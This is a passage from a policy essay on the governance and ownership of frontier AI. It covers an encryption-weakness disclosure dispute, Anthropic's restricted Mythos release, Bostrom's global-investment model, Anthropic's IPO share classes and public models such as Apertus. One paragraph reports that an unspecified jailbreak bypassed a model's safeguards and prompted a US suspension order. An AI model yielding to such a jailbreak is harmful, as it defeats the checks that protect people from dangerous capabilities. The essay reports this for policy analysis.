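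Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, treats publication and research as separate questions, which the reports had not done. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing a weakness while engineers still need time to repair it, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less certain which methods are safe. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI developers, who cited her in their statement, have their own interest in continuing.

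Her argument depends partly on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. A pause could give banks and governments time to change their systems before anyone had a working attack if foreign laboratories needed five years, but it would achieve little if they needed only a few months. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But those estimates concern AI models in general, and a laboratory with an equally good model may not be looking for the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which is better evidence that others could follow.

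According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work. Goldwasser's distinction between research and disclosure is less useful if a laboratory cannot keep its results secret, because spies could then steal each discovery. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to secure the laboratories better, or to limit who does the work, than to stop all research, since rivals could still make the discoveries themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

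The dispute fits the first three premises of the case for public control rather well. Nearly everyone with a bank account depends on encryption, a few companies learned that some of it was weaker than people had thought, and those companies chose whom to tell. They told the American government, although the same mathematics protects people in Kenya and France. But the public body that stepped in was not very accountable. It reportedly exercised a veto through private requests, which outsiders learned of mainly from unnamed sources. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as helping to protect American ones, so seeing new weaknesses first would also give it a chance to exploit them. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government would classify it.

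VandeHei reported that the agency also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was smart. Few other public bodies could match the agency's expertise. A legislature could keep that expertise and still require the agency to publish how many models it blocks, give companies a right of appeal and let a separate body decide when to warn the public.

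### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had already faced a similar problem in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Those flaws could be repaired by software companies or exploited by criminals. In April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included eleven launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

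Anthropic chose the partners and set the security requirements they had to meet. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools eventually, but had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also warned that many other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

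The American government may have influenced who got access to the model from the start. Singh (2026) noted in *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos* that a news report in early May claimed the government opposed a wider release. European institutions were among those left out. Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against the model, and that excluding them could deepen Europe's dependence on American suppliers.

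Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said it would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. By the end of May, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

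This sequence gives some support to the claim that competitors limit one another, because a customer refused by one company got help from another, and the first company then changed its position. But the Commission was also threatening to use its legal powers, so competition may not have been the reason. Two companies can also adopt the same restrictions, and an organisation that neither trusts then has nobody to appeal to. In September, OpenAI at first limited its Astra model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

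On 12 June the American government took over the decision for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic had no way to check nationality inside shared cloud systems, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

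The government acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked one specific ability in one instance, and that this did not justify such a broad order. The company did not object to a government veto in principle. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement calling for a power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

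Other governments found that they had to negotiate with Washington. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. The European Union opened talks with the White House. French leaders called for more support for Mistral, a French developer, and the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, asked for cooperation on frontier AI, according to *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026). By late June the dispute seemed to be easing, after Anthropic's chief executive met President Trump at the G7 summit.

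For Europeans, then, intervention by a public body made access worse. Anthropic had excluded most of them but was slowly lengthening its list when the American government excluded them all in a day. The government also cut off American customers, though it had not said it wanted to. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, a fast and broad order may still have been the right decision, and a private company with revenue at stake was poorly placed to make it. A joint body of allied states might have treated Europe better, but it would have needed a way to act just as quickly. The order only gave the American government a veto. Under full public ownership, the government might have chosen a different list of partners in April or kept the model for its own use.

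### Whom people say they trust

Surveys suggest that many people trust neither companies nor governments with AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. Of these, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. About 1,000 AI experts who were asked similar questions were nearly as sceptical, with 55% doubting the companies and 53% the government.

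The two questions are about different jobs, so the three-point gap among the public does not mean that Americans would rather have companies in charge. Someone might doubt that Congress can write good rules and still want it to try.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies greatly between countries. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively, and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI*. About 89% of Indians trusted their own country to do so, against 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These results weaken the case for a single American agency governing AI for everyone, though Pew did not ask about such an agency.

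In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about the kinds of regulation they expected. About three-quarters wanted international laws, slightly more than wanted regulation by their own government, though respondents could support both. They were judging the general idea of international laws, without a named organisation, budget or list of members that might put them off.

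Such surveys can show whether people would trust a proposal at first, and where they would distrust it, but not who would govern AI well, because most respondents have no experience of an AI inspectorate or a state-owned frontier developer. Most of these questions were about regulation, and someone who wants the government to inspect OpenAI may not want it to own OpenAI. The surveys also predate the Mythos and cryptography disputes, which gave people new reasons to distrust both sides. The medians give each country the same weight, so Greece, with about 10 million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

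## Private companies with shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies continue developing AI while governments regulate them and people and states everywhere can buy shares in them. This might appeal to someone who distrusts both companies and governments, because each would restrain the other. The proposal covers artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security. Bostrom intends the model for the years before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and offers it mainly so that others can compare it with rival plans.

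### How the model works

The model has five elements:

- Companies developing AGI sell shares widely across the world.
- Governments make it difficult for themselves to seize the companies.
- The companies govern themselves more strictly than large firms usually do.
- They work within a framework for responsible AI that a government defines, or in partnership with that government.
- States add international agreements where these are desirable and feasible.

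Bostrom regards present arrangements as a rough version of this model, so his paper is partly an argument against nationalisation. When he wrote it in mid-2025, anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but only selected investors could buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have since listed on the stock market, so ordinary investors can now buy into at least four of the five leading developers.

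The model could have several competing companies or a single leader, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp. Governments would help AGI Corp get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving competition law so that it could buy those rivals. A company with no close rival could pause to test a dangerous AI system without losing its lead, but its customers would have no alternative supplier, and a mistake by its board would matter far more. When several companies compete, one company's restraint achieves less because another can sell what it refuses to sell. Bostrom does not favour either version. If AGI is an ordinary technology, competition should bring lower prices and faster progress, but if it is exceptionally dangerous, a race between companies may be the greater problem.

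AGI Corp could issue shares with unequal votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000, while all three earn a share of the profits. If the company issued a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares, the Class C holders would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. Anyone might be allowed to buy Class A, while Classes B and C could go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The United States could also offer Class C shares to countries that joined its export controls. A cap might limit investors from any one country to about 20% of the company. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he sets no minimum for the public's share of the votes.

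Investors would pay for all this. Anthropic (2026) reports that in November 2026 it sold about 1.103 billion shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $91.6 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares, and no legislature had to approve a budget. Bostrom also expects the model to be quicker to set up than a joint laboratory like CERN or a consortium like the satellite organisation Intelsat, because it relies on existing company law. In *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, Algon (2025) estimates that setup would take months rather than years, though many of the ratings in that comparison are Algon's own judgement.

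### What the host government keeps and gives up

A company's home government would remain powerful. It could forbid a product, stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety and security standards, and require staff to be vetted to keep out spies. Bostrom also suggests placing officials inside the company, because AI may advance too fast for ordinary rule-making. He compares overseeing AI to running a military campaign, which commanders cannot do by issuing regulations.

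In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make these promises believable, Bostrom borrows methods from oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries. AGI Corp could hold some of its intellectual property through companies abroad and spread its data centres over several jurisdictions, so that no single government could seize everything. Political leaders would regularly repeat their pledges and, ideally, write them into laws and treaties.

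The most unusual suggestion is a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would keep running as long as at least four messages arrived. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not. The American government would first have to let foreign states disable computers on its soil, and investors probably don't need to fear a government willing to allow that. Spreading the model's weights over several countries would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

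Bostrom also argues that self-interest would lead rich and politically connected shareholders, in the United States and abroad, to lobby against a seizure.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution gives these owners some protection. It requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. A treaty partner may have no such remedy, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Compensation would satisfy an investor who wanted profits, but not a state that bought shares to influence how a company develops AGI, because the state would lose that influence.

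The American government can also limit foreigners' influence without seizing anything. Bostrom notes that the US committee that reviews foreign investment sometimes caps foreign ownership of defence companies or restricts foreigners' votes. If AI becomes central to national security, a large Chinese stake with full voting rights seems unlikely.

### The inequality argument

Public ownership gives citizens equal votes, which investors do not have, so it can seem fairer than share ownership. Bostrom points out that people in other countries get no vote, and Americans are only about 4.2% of the world's population.

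He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one person holds everything. If everyone in the world is lined up from the person who holds least to the person who holds most, the Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by everyone up to each point in the line. When both axes run from 0 to 1 and B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

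Suppose a fraction *p* of humanity owns everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing. The curve stays at zero until it reaches the owners, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base *p* and height 1, so B = *p*/2 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. For the United States, *p* is 0.042 and the coefficient is about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership around the world is between 0.90 and 0.92. He starts from a published figure of 0.889 for all wealth in 2022 and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of total wealth. Because that gap is so large, the true coefficient for shares could be above his range.

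| Who owns AGI | Share of humanity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, equally | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| Citizens of a coalition, equally | 9% | 0.91 |
| Chinese citizens, equally | about 17% | 0.83 |
| Investors around the world, as unequally as they own shares now | | 0.90 to 0.92 (Bostrom's estimate) |
| Everyone, equally | 100% | 0 |

By this measure, global share ownership is therefore slightly more equal than an American national project. However, a coalition with 9% of the world's people, slightly fewer than live in the United States and the European Union together, would score 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range. His calculation is an argument against nationalisation by the United States, but a weak one against a coalition of that size.

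By the same measure, a Chinese state project would be far more equal than global share ownership if every Chinese citizen had an equal stake. Few people outside China would find this reassuring, and many Chinese citizens would doubt that their stakes were equal. Bostrom calls the assumption of equal influence optimistic even for the United States. He adds that taxing the companies' profits would spread the gains more widely than share ownership alone, but that most of the revenue would by default go to the country where a company is incorporated.

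The Gini coefficient measures inequality of income better than inequality of power. Someone who owns 1% of the shares that earn profits gets 1% of any dividend, whoever owns the rest, but someone with 49% of the votes can lose every decision to an owner with 51%. Fund managers vote on behalf of many small investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives. Savers can move their money, but they rarely choose a pension fund for its views on AI.

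### What a share in Anthropic controls

Anthropic's listing tests whether shares bring influence. It was the biggest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares on a stock exchange, ever. Up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering therefore covered roughly 6% of the company.

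*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describe five classes of shares in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
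| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on almost everything that shareholders decide |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | None of significance | Only on certain protections |

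The company warned buyers of Class A shares in its filing that they would generally be unable to change the result of any vote. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together, which is more than the company and its existing shareholders sold in the IPO. Outside shareholders gain influence mainly when the founders are divided, because the votes of the founders' special share split in the same proportions as the Class A votes if most founders cannot agree on how to cast them. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

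Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to hold the company to its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now chooses most of the board but has no authority over strategy or daily management. In October four of its five seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of the think tank CNAS, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All four made their careers largely in American institutions, although most of the people Anthropic's models affect live outside the United States.

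Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them have left, and that the trust will then take over. As he reads the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

If investors held Anthropic's Class A votes as evenly as Bostrom thinks people hold shares worldwide, which is a generous assumption, the Gini coefficient of those votes, *g*, would be between 0.90 and 0.92. Giving 50.1% of all votes to seven people lowers the rest of the Lorenz curve to 49.9% of its former height. The coefficient for all votes is then 1 − 0.499 × (1 − *g*), or between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for an American national project. The founders have more power than this coefficient reflects, because they win whenever they agree.

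Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, Lichtenberg reported. Bostrom had expected AI companies to want special shares that would let founders protect a mission from impatient investors. This protection can have real benefits. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Shareholders who wanted quick growth could not have outvoted the founders. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it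 is a small example of the restraint that founder control makes possible.

The nurse in Nairobi could have bought one share at the offer price if she had a broker with access to the sale. She would own about one eighteen-billionth of Anthropic and have no practical say in what Claude tells her about two medicines. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Kenyan state fund would have slightly more power than the nurse if it held at least $2 million of shares, because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets shareholders with that much stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if the directors neglect that duty.

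When an AI company joins the stock market, the public gains more oversight than control. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the reasons AI companies might avoid the market, but these rules also inform outsiders. Anyone can now read who controls Anthropic, what it earns and how much compute it has promised to buy.

However, owning shares in a company does not give an investor any right to use its models. When the American government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, a foreign shareholder would have lost access to both while still owning the shares.

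### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's conflict with the American Defence Department tests whether a government can commit to limits on its own use of AI. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a supplier from its contracts.

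In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

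The dispute exposes a gap in the protections that Bostrom proposes. The government did not seize any shares, so property rights in the narrow sense did not fail, but overseas holding companies and scattered data centres do little to protect a supplier from a customer that blacklists it. Google and Amazon had already invested heavily in Anthropic, but having wealthy owners did not prevent the designation either. The company won in California on free speech grounds, which would not help a firm that the government punished for reasons unrelated to speech.

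Bostrom also argues that his model creates a kind of double veto, since a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the government. Anthropic used its veto when it refused to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. It has survived the consequences, and a month after the appeals court's ruling it filed for the largest IPO in history. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. The appeals court's reasoning creates another difficulty. It treats a developer's power over its own models as a reason for the state to distrust the developer, but a company needs that power to exercise its veto.

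Investors were less worried. While the dispute was still unresolved, they paid more than the price range Anthropic had initially proposed. This supports Bostrom's view that people still expect the United States to respect financial claims. It is weaker evidence that they expect the company to remain independent, because a company that obeyed every government request could be an excellent investment.

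### The White House Accord

The fourth element of Bostrom's model is a government framework for responsible AI. The nearest American equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*

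On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI chips, are not among the six.

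Bostrom wants a framework under which the government could stop a company from developing more advanced models until it met certain standards. A company can withdraw from a voluntary accord. The American government stopped a model by other means with its order in June, but companies and investors could not have known in advance which fault would lead to such an order. The accord has so far done little to make these decisions predictable.

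This approach has been fast, though, with the first deadlines about three months after the signing, while a law might take years. If AI progresses as quickly as Bostrom fears, an agreement that officials and companies can revise may be more useful than a detailed statute. The fact that compliance is voluntary may also matter less than it seems, since a company that has watched the Pentagon dispute has good reason to avoid offending the administration. This would give the government leverage, but through the kind of informal pressure that makes investors doubt its promises.

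### Objections and replies

Critics have argued that the model would not work in countries with weak property rights. Algon notes, for example, that the Chinese government restricts foreign investment and has considerable control over Chinese companies. Some critics doubt that even American promises are credible. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to come about, not whether it would be desirable. On American credibility, he points to the strong demand for American government bonds. The first reply is fair but incomplete, because Bostrom recommends the model partly for being realistic. If it can work only in the United States and a few similar countries, everyone else must accept an American company under American law or build an alternative. Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy shares is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and hopes only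 that it would make them less hurried or ambitious.

Others object that ownership has nothing to do with the worst dangers. A company with a million shareholders could still build a system it cannot control, or sell one that helps a terrorist. Bostrom answers that governments can add safety rules to his model as they can to any other, and that he means it for the near and medium term. His model therefore relies on regulation for safety, and the accord is a weak start. The single-company version would do more for safety because it removes the pressure to race, but it also requires governments to suppress every serious competitor. Algon accepts in the summary that people who want to pause AI need a different proposal.

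Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objects to the model's incentives. He believes the founders and first investors of AGI companies have made human extinction more likely, and that protecting their shares would reward them for it. Bostrom replies that societies do not generally tax people for increasing such risks, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for responding to the incentives of the time. He thinks praise and blame are better tools. He says higher taxes on enormous gains would be compatible with his model, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%.

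That is a better reply to a demand for confiscation than to Dai's point about incentives. A tax announced today would not be retroactive for the people who start the next AI company, and it could discourage reckless founders. The pledges that reassure investors would make such a tax harder to pass. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% of them would keep about $4 billion. The donations would reduce the financial reward that troubles Dai, but the founders would still hold 50.1% of the votes.

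## Public computing power and publicly owned models

A government that buys shares in Anthropic gets almost no say over what Claude says. It could instead spend the money on chips or a model of its own and leave the private companies in business. Americans call this a public option, a term they mostly use for a government health insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. Nobody would have to use a public AI model instead of a private one such as ChatGPT.

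The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at an American university, made a broad proposal of this kind in September 2024. It wanted the American government to own chips, data and models, and to regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Glenn Lockwood went through the proposal line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* and rejected most of it. He works in the AI infrastructure business and has long experience of government supercomputing.

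### Four instruments

| Instrument | What the public pays for | Rights the public gains | Rights that companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machines | Chips, buildings and staff | Deciding who may use the machines | All rights over the models they train there, unless the terms of access differ |
| Vouchers for private clouds | Computing time | Use, until the voucher runs out | All the others |
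| Publicly trained models | Researchers, data and computing time | Directing, inspecting and releasing the model | Control of the chips, if the model runs on a commercial cloud |
| Utility-style duties | A regulator | Use on fair terms, and usually some inspection | Directing the model and taking the profit, within the rules |

A state that owns a supercomputer does not own what people make with it. A start-up could train a model there for free, keep the weights secret and then sell itself to Google. The state can prevent this by attaching conditions to the computing time. In *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) mention requiring majority public stakes in successful innovations.

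India runs a large scheme that works much like a voucher. Private firms own the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 chips, which researchers and start-ups could rent for around 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour. Vouchers are quick to introduce because the chips already exist. They also spare the state from building what Martin Tisné, quoted in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, called "white elephant" data centres, which stand underused. But a fixed voucher buys half as many hours if the price of computing doubles, and the cloud company can still cut off the customer.

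### Treating AI companies as utilities

An equal-access rule would require a company to serve all its customers on the same terms. Google, for example, could not put Anthropic, its customer and rival, at the back of the queue when chips ran short. Such a rule is harder to apply to dangerous models. A strict version would have forbidden Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator would have to allow exceptions for safety, then check that companies did not use them to shut out rivals.

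Price rules usually let a company recover its costs plus a set return. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to run, and the regulator allows a 10% return on the investment. If the equipment lasts five years, the company may charge $400 million in the first year: $200 million towards the building cost, $100 million for running costs and $100 million in profit. If it lasts only three years, the figure rises to about $533 million. The company would argue for three years and its customers for five, since nobody knows how long today's AI chips will stay useful.

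A separation rule would stop one company from owning two linked businesses. In 1906 the United States barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mines could overcharge rival mines or refuse to serve them. The Vanderbilt group suggested similar barriers between chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, which could force Google to give up either its cloud business or its models. Lockwood objects that railways and coal are each useful alone, whereas a data centre needs AI chips and the chips need a model. But a data centre can run anyone's model, just as a railway can carry anyone's coal, so its owner has the same opportunity to favour its own models.

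Lockwood also asks what would stop AI companies from moving to countries without such rules, since AI developers, unlike power companies, can serve their customers from abroad. A country with a large market can still impose conditions on anyone who sells there. A small country has much less leverage, but it could ask for something simpler, such as the power to shut off a model in an emergency. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have this power and told an interviewer that it "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Her government would gain a veto within Barbados, and the seller would lose only the income from one small market.

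### Apertus

*Switzerland Shows Us an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the Swiss model Apertus as the world's most advanced public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, training data, code and a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour.

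The team trained it on Alps, a supercomputer that CSCS runs for many kinds of science. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). The main training run took about three months and used more than 6 million chip-hours. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to supply that many chip-hours in less than four hours.

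About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed. The project, including experiments, may have used 10 million chip-hours. At the commercial rates Sanders and Schneier assume, $6 to $10 an hour, these would cost $60 million to $100 million. Switzerland had already bought the machine, Alps, so this is an estimate of what an outside customer would have paid. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, receives 10 million chip-hours a year, about a tenth of what Alps could supply if every chip ran continuously.

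The Apertus team shares the Alps supercomputer with other scientists. CSCS engineers can move chips from one group of users to another by changing labels in software, and they gave the Apertus team extra chips to help it meet its release deadline. In 2026, while the team was training version 1.5, an unrelated project needed all of Alps for about two weeks. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the team had to work with only nights and weekends. The team's data collection also sent repeated requests to blacklisted websites, which led internet providers to block an address that the whole centre shared.

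Version 1.5 of Apertus came out on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and can process images and sound as well as text. Its best results are in languages that commercial developers neglect. When bilingual judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, they gave the smaller Apertus model 77%. EuroLLM, a European model almost three times as large, scored 3.5%, and a similar-sized model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The judges came from the researchers' circle, but they did not know which model had produced each translation.

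Apertus is much less reliable on facts. On one test of short factual questions, the models attempted more than eight out of every ten and got roughly six or seven wrong. The nurse in Nairobi would be unwise to ask it about her two medicines unless it could consult a trustworthy source. The team did not design this version for agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions without supervision.

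People had downloaded Apertus four million times within a year, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since an organisation may download a model repeatedly or never run it. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own systems, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026). Current AI, a public-interest organisation, compared open-weight models and chose Apertus as the basis of a chatbot (*Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, EPFL). Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 better than the first, but the answers still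 went beyond the supplied documents too often, and Liip had not used it for any client by September.

Swiss voters have less control over Apertus than its public funding might suggest. The public funds the model and may inspect or copy it, but a few university researchers direct it. They drafted its charter themselves, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents. Average agreement with the principles was 97%, but a survey that small is weak evidence of what a country of nine million people thinks. Sanders and Schneier found that the scientists did not want political institutions involved in their decisions. The team intends to create a more democratic process for revising the charter.

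### The Public AI Inference Utility

A free model is little use to someone who has no chips to run it on. The Public AI Inference Utility therefore hosts Apertus on a website where anyone can ask it questions, and lets developers connect their own programs. Metagov, a non-profit, runs the service with money from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Public AI reported that the service attracted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week. The service has offered Apertus 1.5 since the day that version was released, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

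The service relies on donated computing time. Donors have included CSCS, national AI and computing programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore, and two commercial cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cudo. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* explains that software sends each question to a suitable cluster, whichever country it is in. This keeps the service running if one donor's machines fail, but it would not suit a hospital that must keep its patients' data in its own country. That hospital would do better to run its own copy of the model, as Ticino does.

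The Utility's managers hope that governments will eventually provide stable funding. They have also considered advertising and paid subscriptions, which would make the service more like its commercial rivals. Before the launch, AWS helped them work out how many machines they needed (Jourdan, 2026, *Behind the scenes*). AWS describes Public AI as a non-profit with "lean engineering resources". If AWS withdrew, the model would survive, but the free service might slow down or turn people away until another donor replaced AWS.

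### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has so far put most of its public effort into hardware. Its AI factories are public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and young companies use them. By October 2025 the EU and its partner countries had chosen 19, some adding services to existing machines and others awaiting new ones. European and national authorities share the cost, around €10 billion between 2021 and 2027, including the supercomputers. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than twice as many as Alps.

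Companies can apply for free computing time to develop AI. Requests for up to 5,000 chip-hours need little paperwork and get an answer within days, while those above 50,000 go through a fuller review. On a machine the size of JUPITER, 50,000 chip-hours is about two hours at full capacity. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a specialised task, but training a model like Apertus takes more than a hundred times as much.

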